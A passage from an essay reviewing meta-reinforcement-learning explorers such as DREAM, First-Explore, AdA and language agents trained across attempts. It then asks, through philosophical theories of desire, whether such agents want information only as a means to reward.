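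A learned explorer can match the ideal agent here only if it can tell how many choices are left. Wang and colleagues gave their network the number of the current trial in their bandit experiments. The training blocks also matter. If every block started with two untried boxes of these kinds and lasted ten choices, the rule "open B first" would earn exactly as much as the ideal policy, so training on task reward could not favour either one. A network that had learned the simple rule might still open B in a block that lasted only one choice.

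### Exploring and exploiting depend on each other

The calculation above assumes that the agent makes good use of what it finds in B, but an untrained network doesn't. Suppose that after looking in B, it picks the better box with probability $q$. Each later choice then earns $0.3 + 0.5q$ on average, which is more than the 0.6 from always opening A only if $q$ is above 0.6. A network that picks at random has a $q$ of 0.5 and earns 0.55, so looking in B loses reward however long the block is, and the outer loop makes looking rarer. A network that seldom looks then gets little practice at using what it sees, so $q$ stays low.

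Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020). Their example is a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. Searching for the ingredients leads to reward only if the robot already knows how to cook with them, but it can learn to cook only once it can find them.

Their remedy, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. Each training task has an identifying number, like a label on each kitchen. One part of the network turns this number into a short code $z$, and an exploiting policy learns to do the task given $z$. The robot can then learn to cook without searching, because $z$ can encode where the ingredients are. A penalty on the amount of information in $z$ removes details that don't help with the task, such as the colour of the walls.

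A separate exploring policy learns to find out what $z$ contains without seeing the label. Its reward at each step is

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \log q(z \mid \tau_{t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_t) - c$$

where $\tau_t$ is everything it has seen up to step $t$, $q$ is the probability that another part of the network gives to the correct code on that evidence, and $c$ is a small cost for each step. The explorer earns reward whenever what it sees makes the correct code easier to infer. In a new kitchen without a useful label, the explorer goes first, the network infers a code from what it saw, and the exploiting policy uses that code.

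Liu and colleagues proved that if the networks are expressive enough and one exploring trial is long enough to reveal everything relevant, the best solution under these separate objectives also earns the highest possible task reward. They tested DREAM in a grid where coloured buses lead to places the agent may need to reach and grey buses lead nowhere useful. The destinations change from task to task. DREAM's explorer rode the coloured buses and ignored the grey ones. When the researchers removed the penalty on $z$, it rode the grey buses too. A variant of RL² did no better than an agent that didn't explore at all.

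In a 3D test, a sign behind a barrier showed the colour of the object to collect, and the agent lost a point for collecting the wrong one. Only DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The methods that trained exploration and exploitation together learned to avoid all the objects.

### When exploring costs reward

In the 3D test, agents lost points by guessing. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) studied tasks in which exploring itself loses reward at first and is worthwhile only if the agent then exploits reliably. They argue that training a single policy on total reward in these tasks can teach it not to explore, and that further training doesn't help.

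One of their tasks is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The others give 0 on average across blocks, but usually at least one of them is much better than the first. In four of five training runs, an RL² agent learned to pull only the first arm, for a total of 50. When the researchers changed the first arm's reward to 0, RL² averaged 117.9. The change reduced the available reward, but the agent no longer had to give up a guaranteed 0.5 to try another arm.

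First-Explore, their remedy, trains an exploring policy and an exploiting policy that share most of one network. The two policies alternate during training. An exploiting trial counts as a success if its score at least equals the best so far in the block. An exploring trial counts as a success if the exploiting trial right after it beats the best so far. The network learns to imitate its successful trials. After training, the researchers test different numbers of exploring trials before switching to exploiting, and keep the number that brings the most total reward.

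Norman and Clune compared it with three methods that train a single policy: RL², VariBAD and HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training. These were the average total rewards:

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a sure arm | 127.7 | 56.1 | not compared | not compared |
| Treasure room | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

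In the treasure room, the agent moves over a dark grid of objects, two thirds of them traps and the rest treasures. It loses 1 point on average when it steps on an unknown object. To make up for this loss, it must be able to return more than three times to any treasure it finds. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. In the maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64, the agent can see three objects but can't tell which are traps. Both methods learned to spin on the spot there.

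A temporary bonus doesn't necessarily solve the problem. HyperX agents, which were trained with one, moved around more while it lasted but did not learn to use what they found. In the treasure room, they too learned to stay mostly still as the bonus faded, even with ten times as much training. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA, a much larger agent trained on many tasks, might also have trouble giving up immediate reward.

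### Does a separate exploring policy bring back the bonus?

DREAM does bring back a bonus, though a selective one. Over an exploring trial of $n$ steps, the terms in its reward cancel in the same way as in potential-based shaping, leaving

$$\log q(z \mid \tau_n) - \log q(z \mid \tau_0) - nc$$

In shaping, the designer sets the final potential to zero so that the agent's choices can't affect the sum. In DREAM, the final term remains, and it is highest when what the explorer has seen makes the correct code easy to infer. The explorer receives no task reward, but it does receive a small penalty for time. If reward marks what an agent wants as an end, DREAM's explorer mainly wants to be well informed.

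DREAM still selects information for its usefulness rather than its novelty, and then rewards the explorer for obtaining it whether or not anything uses it later. A count-based bonus would reward the first ride on a grey bus as much as the first on a coloured one, while DREAM gives almost nothing for the grey bus once the penalty has removed its destination from $z$.

First-Explore's explorer learns only from the task reward that the exploiting policy earns afterwards, so it gets no credit for discoveries that don't help that policy. But it doesn't weigh that benefit against the reward lost by exploring, since the researchers set the number of exploring trials after training. If they let it act on the last trial of a block, it would presumably explore anyway. Norman and Clune warn that this kind of explorer could be dangerous, because negative rewards have little effect on it. For example,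 a robot chef trying a new recipe might damage the kitchen or endanger people. Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty to the explorer's training.

The conference abstract of *First-Explore, then Exploit* suggests that in complex environments this approach could lead an agent to develop rules of thumb that mimic intrinsic motivations, such as a preference for novel observations. The agent would then have learned something like a novelty bonus that no designer had put in the reward.

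### Scoring the best of several attempts

Nishimori and colleagues also get exploration from task reward, but by changing how they count it. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best result in $M$ attempts:

$$J^M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_M \sim \pi}\big[\max(\mu_{a_1}, \dots, \mu_{a_M})\big]\Big]$$

$\mu_a$ is the reward for action $a$, and the outer average is over the agent's uncertainty about that reward. With $M$ at 1, this is the ordinary objective, and the best policy in the two-box example always opens A. With $M$ at 2, a second attempt at the same box can't improve on the first, so it helps to spread the attempts across both boxes. The best policy then opens B 40% of the time and scores 0.68, compared with 0.6 for always opening A.

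This policy draws all its attempts from the same probabilities, whereas a learned explorer uses one attempt to decide on the next. A poor result carries no penalty if another attempt goes better. In most games a program can't retry from the same moment, so the researchers' algorithm, RePPO, uses its value estimates to predict what other attempts would have brought. They also let $M$ take fractional values, and the best results on four simplified Atari games came at about 1.2 to 1.4. On Craftax, a large survival game, RePPO reached 11.87% of the maximum reward. A standard algorithm reached 9.31% by itself and 11.85% with a bonus for random action.

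Researchers who train language models use similar scores, such as whether any of $k$ answers is correct. They usually assume that each answer's reward is fixed and checkable, whereas ReMax also allows for uncertainty about the reward.

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the exploration they saw in the games looked more like added randomness than a planned search. It also took place during training. When they tested the finished agents on the simplified Atari games, the agents always took the most probable action. Exploration with ReMax therefore helps the outer loop find a good policy, while RL² trains a network to explore in the inner loop, where the network can keep exploring after its weights are frozen.

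## Adaptive agents trained across many tasks

Most of the learned explorers described so far worked in bandit problems, grids and small mazes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) applied the RL² method on a much larger scale. Its agent, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), trained in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. AdA received reward only while it satisfied a task's goal, with no bonus for novelty.

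### XLand and its hidden rules

AdA trains in XLand 2.0, which extends an environment from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task combines a landscape with a game, and some add a second player. Each game has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and AdA earns reward on every frame in which the goal is met. It sees the landscape from a first-person view and receives the goal as a short code.

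AdA's tasks contain what the researchers call production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. When the condition holds, the objects in it vanish and others appear. AdA has to explore because a task can hide a whole rule, one of its objects, or the relation the objects must be in. In the single-player training tasks, the agent typically has to trigger one to four rules in sequence to produce the objects it needs. Up to ten other objects may play no part in this sequence, and some rules can use up a necessary object and make the task unsolvable.

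Bauer and colleagues included the dead ends to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could, a behavior that a count-based bonus would have encouraged.

Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world reset. Training blocks had one to six trials, so what AdA learned from a dead end in one trial could still help it in the next.

### How AdA was trained

AdA's memory is a Transformer, the kind of network used in language models, which can use stored records of earlier steps. By default, these records cover up to 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials. A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt to these tasks.

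The outer loop used a learning algorithm called Muesli. It shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns, and also trains the network to predict rewards, values and its own action probabilities up to four steps ahead. For rewards, training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \left(\hat{r}_i - r_{t+i}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is the predicted reward $i$ steps ahead and $r_{t+i}$ the actual one. A prediction-error bonus would add an error like this to the reward, but Muesli only uses it to improve the predictions.

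Large networks learned poorly from scratch, so the researchers first trained a smaller teacher with 23 million parameters in its Transformer. For its first four billion steps, AdA chose its own actions while an extra training term pulled its action probabilities towards the teacher's, a method called distillation. In a comparison on two-player tasks, a Transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than the small one when it had no teacher, but clearly better when it had one. AdA therefore learned partly by imitating an agent that had already learned to explore, although that agent had been trained on task reward.

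The single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters in total and trained for 100 billion steps. Training it and its teacher took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips.

### From first experiments to a refined solution

In Wrong Pair Disappears, a task AdA had never trained on, the player has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right combination of objects, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. The landscape also blocks much of the view and has drops the player can't climb back up.

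In the first trial or two, AdA brings different objects together until it either produces the cube or reaches a dead end. Once it finds the combination that works, it repeats it in later trials and collects the objects more efficiently, so it holds the cube for more of the trial and earns more reward. When AdA has eight trials, its score in the last one is close to that of a copy given further training on the test tasks.

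Bauer and colleagues call this "hypothesis-driven exploration". Their recordings show that AdA tries combinations and uses the results, but not that it represents hypotheses. A simpler policy of trying new pairs until one works, then repeating it, could produce much the same behavior.

Demonstrations test more directly what the exploring depends on. In the task Same Signature: Match Colours, the player has to bring together two objects of the same colour, but the rules are hidden. On its own, AdA tries various objects to find the right rule. When an expert controls its body for the first trial, AdA triggers the right rule immediately in the second and gets a perfect score. In tasks that need three or more rules, it tends to remember only some of them after a demonstration and keeps exploring.

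So AdA explores less when it gets the information some other way, which suggests that it isn't drawn to exploring for its own sake. But this doesn't show whether information is a means or an end for AdA, since an agent that wanted to know the useful rule for its own sake could also stop exploring once it knew the rule. The demonstration leaves the task's other two rules unexplored, and AdA doesn't delay the reward to test them. This counts somewhat against a strong desire to know how the whole world works, though the reward could outweigh a weaker one.

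### Results and failures

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, with up to 13 trials each, and measured its score in the last trial. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of the tasks. With only one trial, it matched an agent trained only on single trials, so training on longer blocks of trials had not made it worse in that case.

The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. The people first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's, especially over the first few trials. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are more informative than the final scores.

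Larger networks did better for the same number of training steps, particularly on the hardest tasks and when they had more trials. But they needed more computation per step. For a fixed computing budget, performance peaked at around 57 million Transformer parameters. A longer memory also helped, even when a shorter one could already hold the whole block.

Task variety also mattered. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the larger pool. In a separate comparison, increasing the Transformer beyond 42 million parameters made performance worse when every task took place in an empty room, but performance kept improving up to at least 75 million parameters when the landscapes varied.

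The length of the training blocks affected how long agents kept learning. Agents trained on blocks of at most six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. When the researchers raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the memory to match, agents kept adapting over blocks lasting more than half an hour.

AdA failed some tasks that people could solve. In one called Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which AdA didn't discover even after a human demonstration. Tasks where one object must move another were extremely rare in its training.

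A simpler failure is better evidence of how AdA explores. In one navigation task, the player sees a yellow cube at the start, loses sight of it, and then has to choose between two paths. The yellow cube is on the right. Bauer and colleagues report that AdA tends to explore only the left-hand path for several trials, earning no reward, but reliably takes the right-hand path after one demonstration. They suspect that training biased it towards going left or towards black cubes, one of which is on the left. After the first failed trial, AdA would have gained both more information and more reward by going right.

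### Does AdA explore more when it has more time?

The best choice in the two-box example depended on how many choices were left. AdA's inputs include the number of trials remaining, the time left in the current trial and the time until the last trial begins, so its choices can also depend on how much time is left.

Bauer and colleagues checked whether AdA uses the number of trials in a block by comparing its first-trial scores in blocks of one trial and blocks of eight. An agent that gave up early reward to learn more when seven more trials remained should score lower in the first trial of the longer blocks. AdA's first-trial scores were almost the same for both block lengths across the whole range of tasks. The researchers concluded that AdA doesn't use the number of trials to change its behaviour in any way that affects its score.

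They suggest that this may already be the best policy for XLand, or that it may be a limitation of the training, which counted the reward from every trial and discounted later rewards. The discounting could make the agent short-sighted. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA would have trouble giving up immediate reward, which fits the second explanation.

The first is also plausible. In the room with the cabinet, looking inside means giving up a sure point from the shelf. Wrong Pair Disappears offers no sure point, and the agent earns nothing until it finds the right combination, so it should experiment even in a single trial. In another of the hand-designed tasks, three spheres lie in different places and holding the right one creates the goal object, but the player has time to reach only one per trial. The best first move is to pick a sphere at random, however many trials remain.

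The test also measured scores rather than exploration, and AdA could have explored differently in the longer blocks without lowering its score. Eight trials is also more than AdA had in training, so it may not have learned how to use such a long block. The result provides no evidence that AdA's exploration depends on how many trials remain, but a fairer test would need tasks where exploring means giving up some reward.

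### A curriculum based on surprise

Most randomly chosen XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from, so Bauer and colleagues had a separate program choose AdA's training tasks. Ideally, the program would choose tasks by regret, which is how much more reward the best possible policy would earn on a task than the agent does. Since nobody knows the best policy for each task, the program estimates regret from the agent's errors.

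For the main agents, the estimate was the average size of the error in the value predictions,

$$\left|\,r_t + \gamma \hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t\,\right|$$

where $\hat{v}_t$ is the estimated value at step $t$. This is the same $\delta$ that learners use to update their value estimates, without its sign. It is large when things turn out much better or much worse than the agent expected.

The program kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest scores on this measure. AdA trained on these tasks, and a new task was added only if its score exceeded the lowest in the archive. The program counted errors only from the last trial of each block. Errors are often high in early trials because the agent is exploring, whereas a high error at the end suggests that it still hasn't learned the task.

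The researchers also tried two versions of the measure based on the network's own predictions. One compared the predicted value of the next situation with the value estimated once the agent got there. The other did the same with action probabilities. The action-probability version matched the standard measure when agents had 13 trials but did worse when they had one. The predicted-value version generally did worse. The main agents used neither version.

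These measures are closely related to curiosity bonuses. Bauer and colleagues cite the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 paper "Curious model-building control systems" for the idea of scoring tasks this way. But AdA never received the errors as reward. Its memory was cleared after each block, and the outer loop gave its actions no credit for rewards in later blocks, so training couldn't favour actions that led to more surprising tasks. Agent57 had the opposite arrangement, in which policies earned reward for novelty and a controller chose among them by task score.

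Agents trained with this curriculum did much better than agents trained on randomly chosen tasks, and the tasks in the archive became more complex as training went on.

A curriculum can also change how much an agent explores without changing its reward. Suppose the robot with the shelf and the cabinet were trained in rooms chosen so that three cabinets in ten held 5 points, instead of one in ten. Opening the cabinet for the first time would then yield 1.5 points on average, more than the shelf's 1, so the robot would learn to open it even on a single visit. In ordinary rooms, this habit would lose the robot an average of half a point on each single visit.

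To an observer, this agent would look just like a bonus agent with a taste for novelty. But if it has beliefs and desires at all, a simpler explanation is that it wants tokens and overestimates how much opening cabinets will help it get them. So opening cabinets when it isn't worthwhile is not enough to show that an agent wants information for its own sake.

AdA is rewarded only for its tasks, but that reward does not fully explain why it explores as it does. Its exploration also depends on the tasks the program selected, the teacher AdA imitated, and the dead ends that penalized careless experiments. If an agent wants as an end only what it is rewarded for, none of these gives AdA an additional end. They matter more if an agent's ends depend on what training selected for, because that selection involved more than the reward.

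### Language agents that learn to explore

Since AdA, researchers have applied similar training to language models and continued to work on other kinds of agent. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent with a long memory that was tested on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its success rates were up to about 40 percentage points higher than those of other methods.

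The language agents are often described as curious or exploratory, but they differ in what their training favours. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used ten kinds of text task that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and murder mysteries. They had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt each task many times, then trained it to prefer the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over a randomly chosen worse one. Average success rose by 47% in relative terms. Training only on the other kinds of task raised the success rate on a bandit problem from 42% to 62%, but helped little on the code-breaking game Mastermind.

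Tajwar and colleagues say they want the model to gather only the information it needs for the task, and they distinguish this aim from that of exploration bonuses. Despite the paper's title, this training doesn't reward curiosity in the usual sense. A question that reveals something interesting but irrelevant uses up a turn, which makes the attempt less likely to be preferred.

In one experiment, they also chose training tasks with a curriculum, and this one does contain an exploration bonus. The program picks the group of tasks $k$ with the highest value of

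$$\theta_k = \frac{s_k}{n_k} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log \sum_j n_j}{n_k}}$$

where $n_k$ is how often it has sampled the group and $s_k/n_k$ is the group's average learning potential, measured by how much the model's results vary from attempt to attempt. The second term is larger for groups the program has rarely tried. As with AdA, novelty affects what the model practises on but not what its training favours within a task. After three rounds on twenty questions, success was 1.4 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen tasks.

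Jiang and colleagues gave their model up to three attempts at each task, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The attempts ended at the first success, and each failed attempt multiplied the value of a later success by 0.6, so success was worth 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third. An agent that could succeed on the first attempt had no reason to explore instead, because it would lose at least 4 points and, once it succeeded, would have no attempts left in which to use a better solution. AdA's blocks continued after a success, so it could reuse what it had found.

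The results still show an early cost and a later gain. On Minesweeper, the agent succeeded on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Within three attempts, the figures were 74.4% and 55.1%. (This is a gain of 19 points, and the gain on the shopping site was 14. The paper's abstract gives these two figures the other way round.)

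After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and how to do better. During training, the note receives the reward earned on the next attempt. On Minesweeper, agents that kept only these notes succeeded within three attempts 80.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for agents that kept only the record of their moves. So the model was learning to produce useful information for itself as well as to look for it. The variety in its solutions was already present in the untrained model, which varied its moves most. Ordinary training removed much of that variety, while training across attempts preserved more of it.

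In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a model three attempts whether or not it succeeded, and rewarded it for the number of successes. They trained it on five games, such as Hangman and Blackjack, and tested it on two others. By the third attempt, it solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind codes. A model trained on single attempts at the same games solved 45% and 21%.

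They also counted how many new places the model visited in the maze after failing:

| | Second attempt, after one failure | Third attempt, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Trained on single attempts | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| Trained across three attempts | 4.69 | 1.48 |

On the second attempt, most of the increase came with ordinary training, and training across attempts added only a little. Lin and colleagues say that the model learned to reflect on its failures without being explicitly told to. But they did prompt it to use information from earlier attempts to succeed faster, so both the prompt and the reward gave it a reason to learn from those attempts.

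Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, rewarded each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If $R_n$ is the score on attempt $n$ and the score before the first attempt counts as 0, three attempts earn

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

The terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving only the final score. The researchers note that their agent therefore has no incentive to do well in its first two attempts. In practice, they discounted later attempts, so the terms don't cancel exactly and an early success still earns some credit. On Sokoban, the agent's success rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3% over repeated attempts.

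If early attempts don't count, an agent loses nothing by exploring during them. An agent trained this way may explore a great deal, but this is little evidence of how much it would give up for information. Lin and colleagues counted every success, so their model had to trade off what it might learn against a success it could have now.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) directly compares training with and without a bonus, using a model that answers questions by searching for paragraphs of text. One version earned reward only for correct answers. Another earned an extra 0.1 for finding a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had found. The version without the bonus improved more, but a hardware problem stopped the other one after 700 of its 1,000 training steps, so the comparison isn't fair. The paper suggests that the bonus had little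 to add because the original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem.

Before this training, all the language agents had learned from large amounts of human writing, which describes people investigating things both for practical reasons and out of curiosity. Reward may have strengthened habits of exploring that they already had. AdA and its teacher learned without any human examples, so AdA is a clearer case of an agent that learned to explore because exploring earned reward.

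The language agents that learned across attempts all repeated the same task or faced the same opponent within a block. *Connect the Dots* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of earlier work and trains models for agents that stay in use for a long time. Such an agent may learn something in one task that is useful only in another, which makes it harder to tell in advance what information will be worth having.

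## The view that the learned explorer wants information only as a means

The RL² and AdA agents received reward only for doing tasks. On the simplest account, such an agent wants whatever earns task reward and explores only to get it. Its desire for information came from the pursuit of task reward and still depends on it, so on this view the desire is derived in both origin and role, unlike the basic desire for novelty of an agent with a built-in curiosity bonus. One argument for this view starts from what drives learning in each agent, and another from what it is to want something as a means.

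### What the learning treats as reward

Many philosophers hold that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. By that standard the two robots look alike, since both cross the floor and open the cabinet. But a disposition may not be enough. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recalls the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

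The reward theory of desire avoids this result by tying desire to learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder developed it from Fred Dretske's 1988 view that desires determine what drives reward-based learning. In Schroeder's 2004 version, to desire something is to be organised so that representing it helps produce the signal that drives this learning. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder restated the theory in 2014 as an account of final desires only. They thought that instrumental desires had nothing interesting about them apart from their connection to final desires.

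They start from what people already associate with desire, chiefly deliberate action, and look for the brain system that causes it. They conclude that desires are states of the system that learns from reward. In one example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, matches his partner's step and sees her smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, then he wanted the smile, probably as a realizer of something he wants for its own sake, such as her approval.

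Arpaly and Schroeder were writing about creatures with brains, so applying the theory to the robots goes beyond what they propose. Suppose the learned explorer has three visits to a new room and doesn't discount later rewards. Opening the cabinet first brings in 3.3 points on average, against 3 for always going to the shelf, so a well-trained robot values the room at 3.3. Nine times out of ten it finds the cabinet empty. It has then earned nothing and can expect 2 points from the shelf on its other visits, so the error that drives its learning is

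$$\delta = 0 + 2 - 3.3 = -1.3$$

The robot now knows as much about the cabinet as it would if the cabinet had been full, but the sum includes no reward for knowing it. A bonus agent would receive 0.6 instead of 0. Once trained, it expects the 0.6, so the bonus no longer surprises it, but its learning signal would be 0.6 lower if the bonus failed to arrive. Novelty therefore contributes directly to the bonus agent's learning signal, whereas information affects the learned explorer's signal only by changing how many tokens it can expect. On the reward theory, the bonus agent would have a final desire for novelty and a realizer desire to open this particular cabinet, while the learned explorer would have a final desire for tokens.

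This argument is only as good as the learning-based theory of desire behind it. The encyclopedia describes learning-based theories as the least plausible at first sight, since nobody gets the idea of desire by studying reward-based learning. On such a theory, a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to act. Anyone who finds this consequence absurd will reject the theory before using it to compare the two robots, though a theory that required feelings would be much harder to apply to either one.

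Schroeder's formula also requires that the creature's own representation of a thing help produce the signal. A bonus for failed predictions fits this requirement well, because it comes from networks that model what the agent sees. A token fits less well, because the game program awards the point whether or not the robot represents the token. A defender could reply that the robot's value estimates also enter $\delta$ and depend on how it represents its surroundings. Still, the theory supports the bonus agent's desire for novelty more firmly than the learned explorer's desire for tokens.

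### Expected reward and good news

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but disagrees about which states they are. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the states that track the reward a creature is receiving, while Pober identifies them with the states that track the reward it expects.

One of Pober's examples is Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Since eating the bar produces no reward, the original theory implies that he did not want it. The theory's defenders can say that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the Milky Way.

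Pober proposes that to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. The main argument for this revision is about timing. Desires cause people to try to get things, but received reward arrives only with the thing itself or after it, too late to cause the attempt. Expected reward rises as soon as the prospect comes to mind, which is early enough to cause it.

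Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option because predictions are true or false, while desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that tomorrow will be sunny in Boston, but differ in what a person should do with them. Someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny should give up the belief if the morning is grey, whereas someone who wants it to be sunny, and owns a machine that controls the weather, should switch the machine on.

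The original theory implies that a bonus agent stops wanting novelty once its designer switches the bonus off, because novelty no longer adds to its reward. On Pober's revision, the agent could still want novelty for as long as it expects novelty to bring reward, as Homer wanted the Milky Way. Pober's version seems closer to how such an agent behaves, since the agent may keep opening cabinets on last visits.

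The revision might also seem to imply that the learned explorer wants information, because news changes its expectations. Suppose someone fits a lamp by the door that lights up when the cabinet is full. A robot that knows what the lamp means, and has three visits ahead, expects 4.2 points before it sees the lamp. If the lamp is lit, the expected total rises to 15, so $\delta$ is 10.8 although the robot hasn't earned a point.

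Pober's account blocks that step. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, the dopamine cells in their midbrains responded when the juice arrived. Later they responded to the light and no longer to the juice, which by then held no surprise. The monkeys had not come to want a blinking light. On Pober's theory, a monkey wants juice just in case its reward system responds to signs of juice, so the response to the light is what its desire for juice consists in. Pober adds that such cues are not instrumental desires either. (A cue can come to be wanted for its own sake, as Pober grants in a note, but that takes a further change.)

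The arithmetic is also evidence against the quick conclusion. When the lamp is dark, as it is nine times out of ten, the expected total falls from 4.2 to 3, so $\delta$ is −1.2. The rises and falls average to zero over all rooms, as they must for any agent whose estimates are accurate. If the jump at good news were the robot's reason for looking at the lamp, the drop at bad news would be an equally good reason not to look. The lamp is worth having because the robot expects 4.2 points with it and 3.3 without it, and the extra 0.9 comes entirely from tokens.

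Wanting good news also differs from wanting to know. Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, describes Tom, who has texted Judy to ask whether she likes him and badly wants her to answer "Yes". He wants that answer as a sign that she likes him, not because he thinks it would cause her to. A person can even want a sign without wanting to know about it. Dealy's Patrick, who loves alligators, believes that a perfect forecaster spared an alligator if and only if she predicted rain in Bangkok tomorrow. He hopes it will rain but has no wish to find out whether it does. A robot that wanted the lamp to be lit would be like Tom, whereas one that wanted information would want to see the lamp whether it was lit or dark.

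Both versions of the reward theory therefore favour the same answer for the learned explorer, even when it explores too much. They disagree about addiction. On Pober's reading of the neuroscience, an addict's reward system keeps predicting more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the extra pull as something added to the desire, while Pober treats it as part of the desire. The robot trained in rooms with unusually many full cabinets has a similar fault, but its mistake does not amount to a desire for information as an end under either theory.

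### Nothing beyond the end and the belief

The second argument does not depend on reward. In his half of the symposium *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt, 2004), Michael Smith understands instrumental rationality as a kind of coherence between what people want for its own sake and what they believe about means. He also claims that an instrumental desire is "nothing over and above" the final desire and the means-end belief that explain it. In Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health, the man's desire to exercise consists in his desire for health and his belief that exercise promotes it, suitably related.

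If the same holds for the learned explorer, then its desire for information is just a desire for tokens together with a belief that looking around helps to get them, and it has no separate desire for information that could be basic. The bonus agent differs because novelty earns it reward even when it leads to no tokens, so a desire for tokens and a belief about cabinets would not explain everything it does.

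Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* (2023) supports part of this view. Rationalists such as Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard argue that wanting an end can't by itself explain why someone is moved to take the means, and that a full explanation must include a faculty of reason that responds to norms independent of desire. Finlay replies that to desire an end is already to engage in mental activity aimed at bringing it about, so motivation towards the means comes with the desire.

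An agent with a separate desire for the means would also seem to count the same benefit twice. Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, imagines a perfectly rational person who wants an end with a certain strength and knows that one action is necessary and sufficient for it. The desire for the end already motivates the action with that strength. If a separate desire for the action added its own force, the person would be more strongly motivated to act than the end justifies.

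The ideal explorer fits this argument closely, because its value formula already includes the later tokens a first look can bring. Adding a separate term for information would sometimes make it look when looking loses more than it gains. A designer who gives a novelty bonus to an agent that already plans for what it might learn is, in effect, adding such a term.

In the comments on Pruss's post, Heath White objected that desires aren't forces that add up like water pressure. White also pointed out that similar reasoning about beliefs would lead to an implausible conclusion. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, may come to believe that the match is off, but few would say that this third belief is nothing more than the first two.

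### Cox's argument from how desires come and go

Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, looks for the best argument for Smith's claim and first rejects a popular one. Suppose Jane wants to stay healthy, believes that exercise is a means to that, and is fully rational. It then seems impossible for her not to want to exercise. According to the popular argument, her desire to exercise must therefore consist in her desire for health, her belief about exercise, and her rationality.

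Cox replies that the argument fails on either meaning of "fully rational". If it means that Jane obeys every principle of rationality, then wanting to exercise is part of what makes her fully rational, just as paying one's taxes is part of obeying the law. Her rationality therefore can't be part of what her desire consists in. If it means that she is disposed to obey those principles, Jane could still not want to exercise, because a disposition can fail to show itself even when nothing prevents it.

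Cox's preferred argument starts from how instrumental desires change over time. When a rational person comes to want an end and believes that some action is a means to it, they come to want the action too. If they want the action only as a means, they stop wanting it when they stop wanting the end or stop believing that the action leads to it. Two hypotheses could explain this pattern. On the causal hypothesis, the desire for the end and the belief produce a separate desire for the means, and losing either one later removes it. On the constitutive hypothesis, the desire for the means consists of the desire for the end and the belief, so it has to come and go with them.

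Cox gives three reasons to prefer the constitutive hypothesis:

- It needs fewer states and fewer connections between them.
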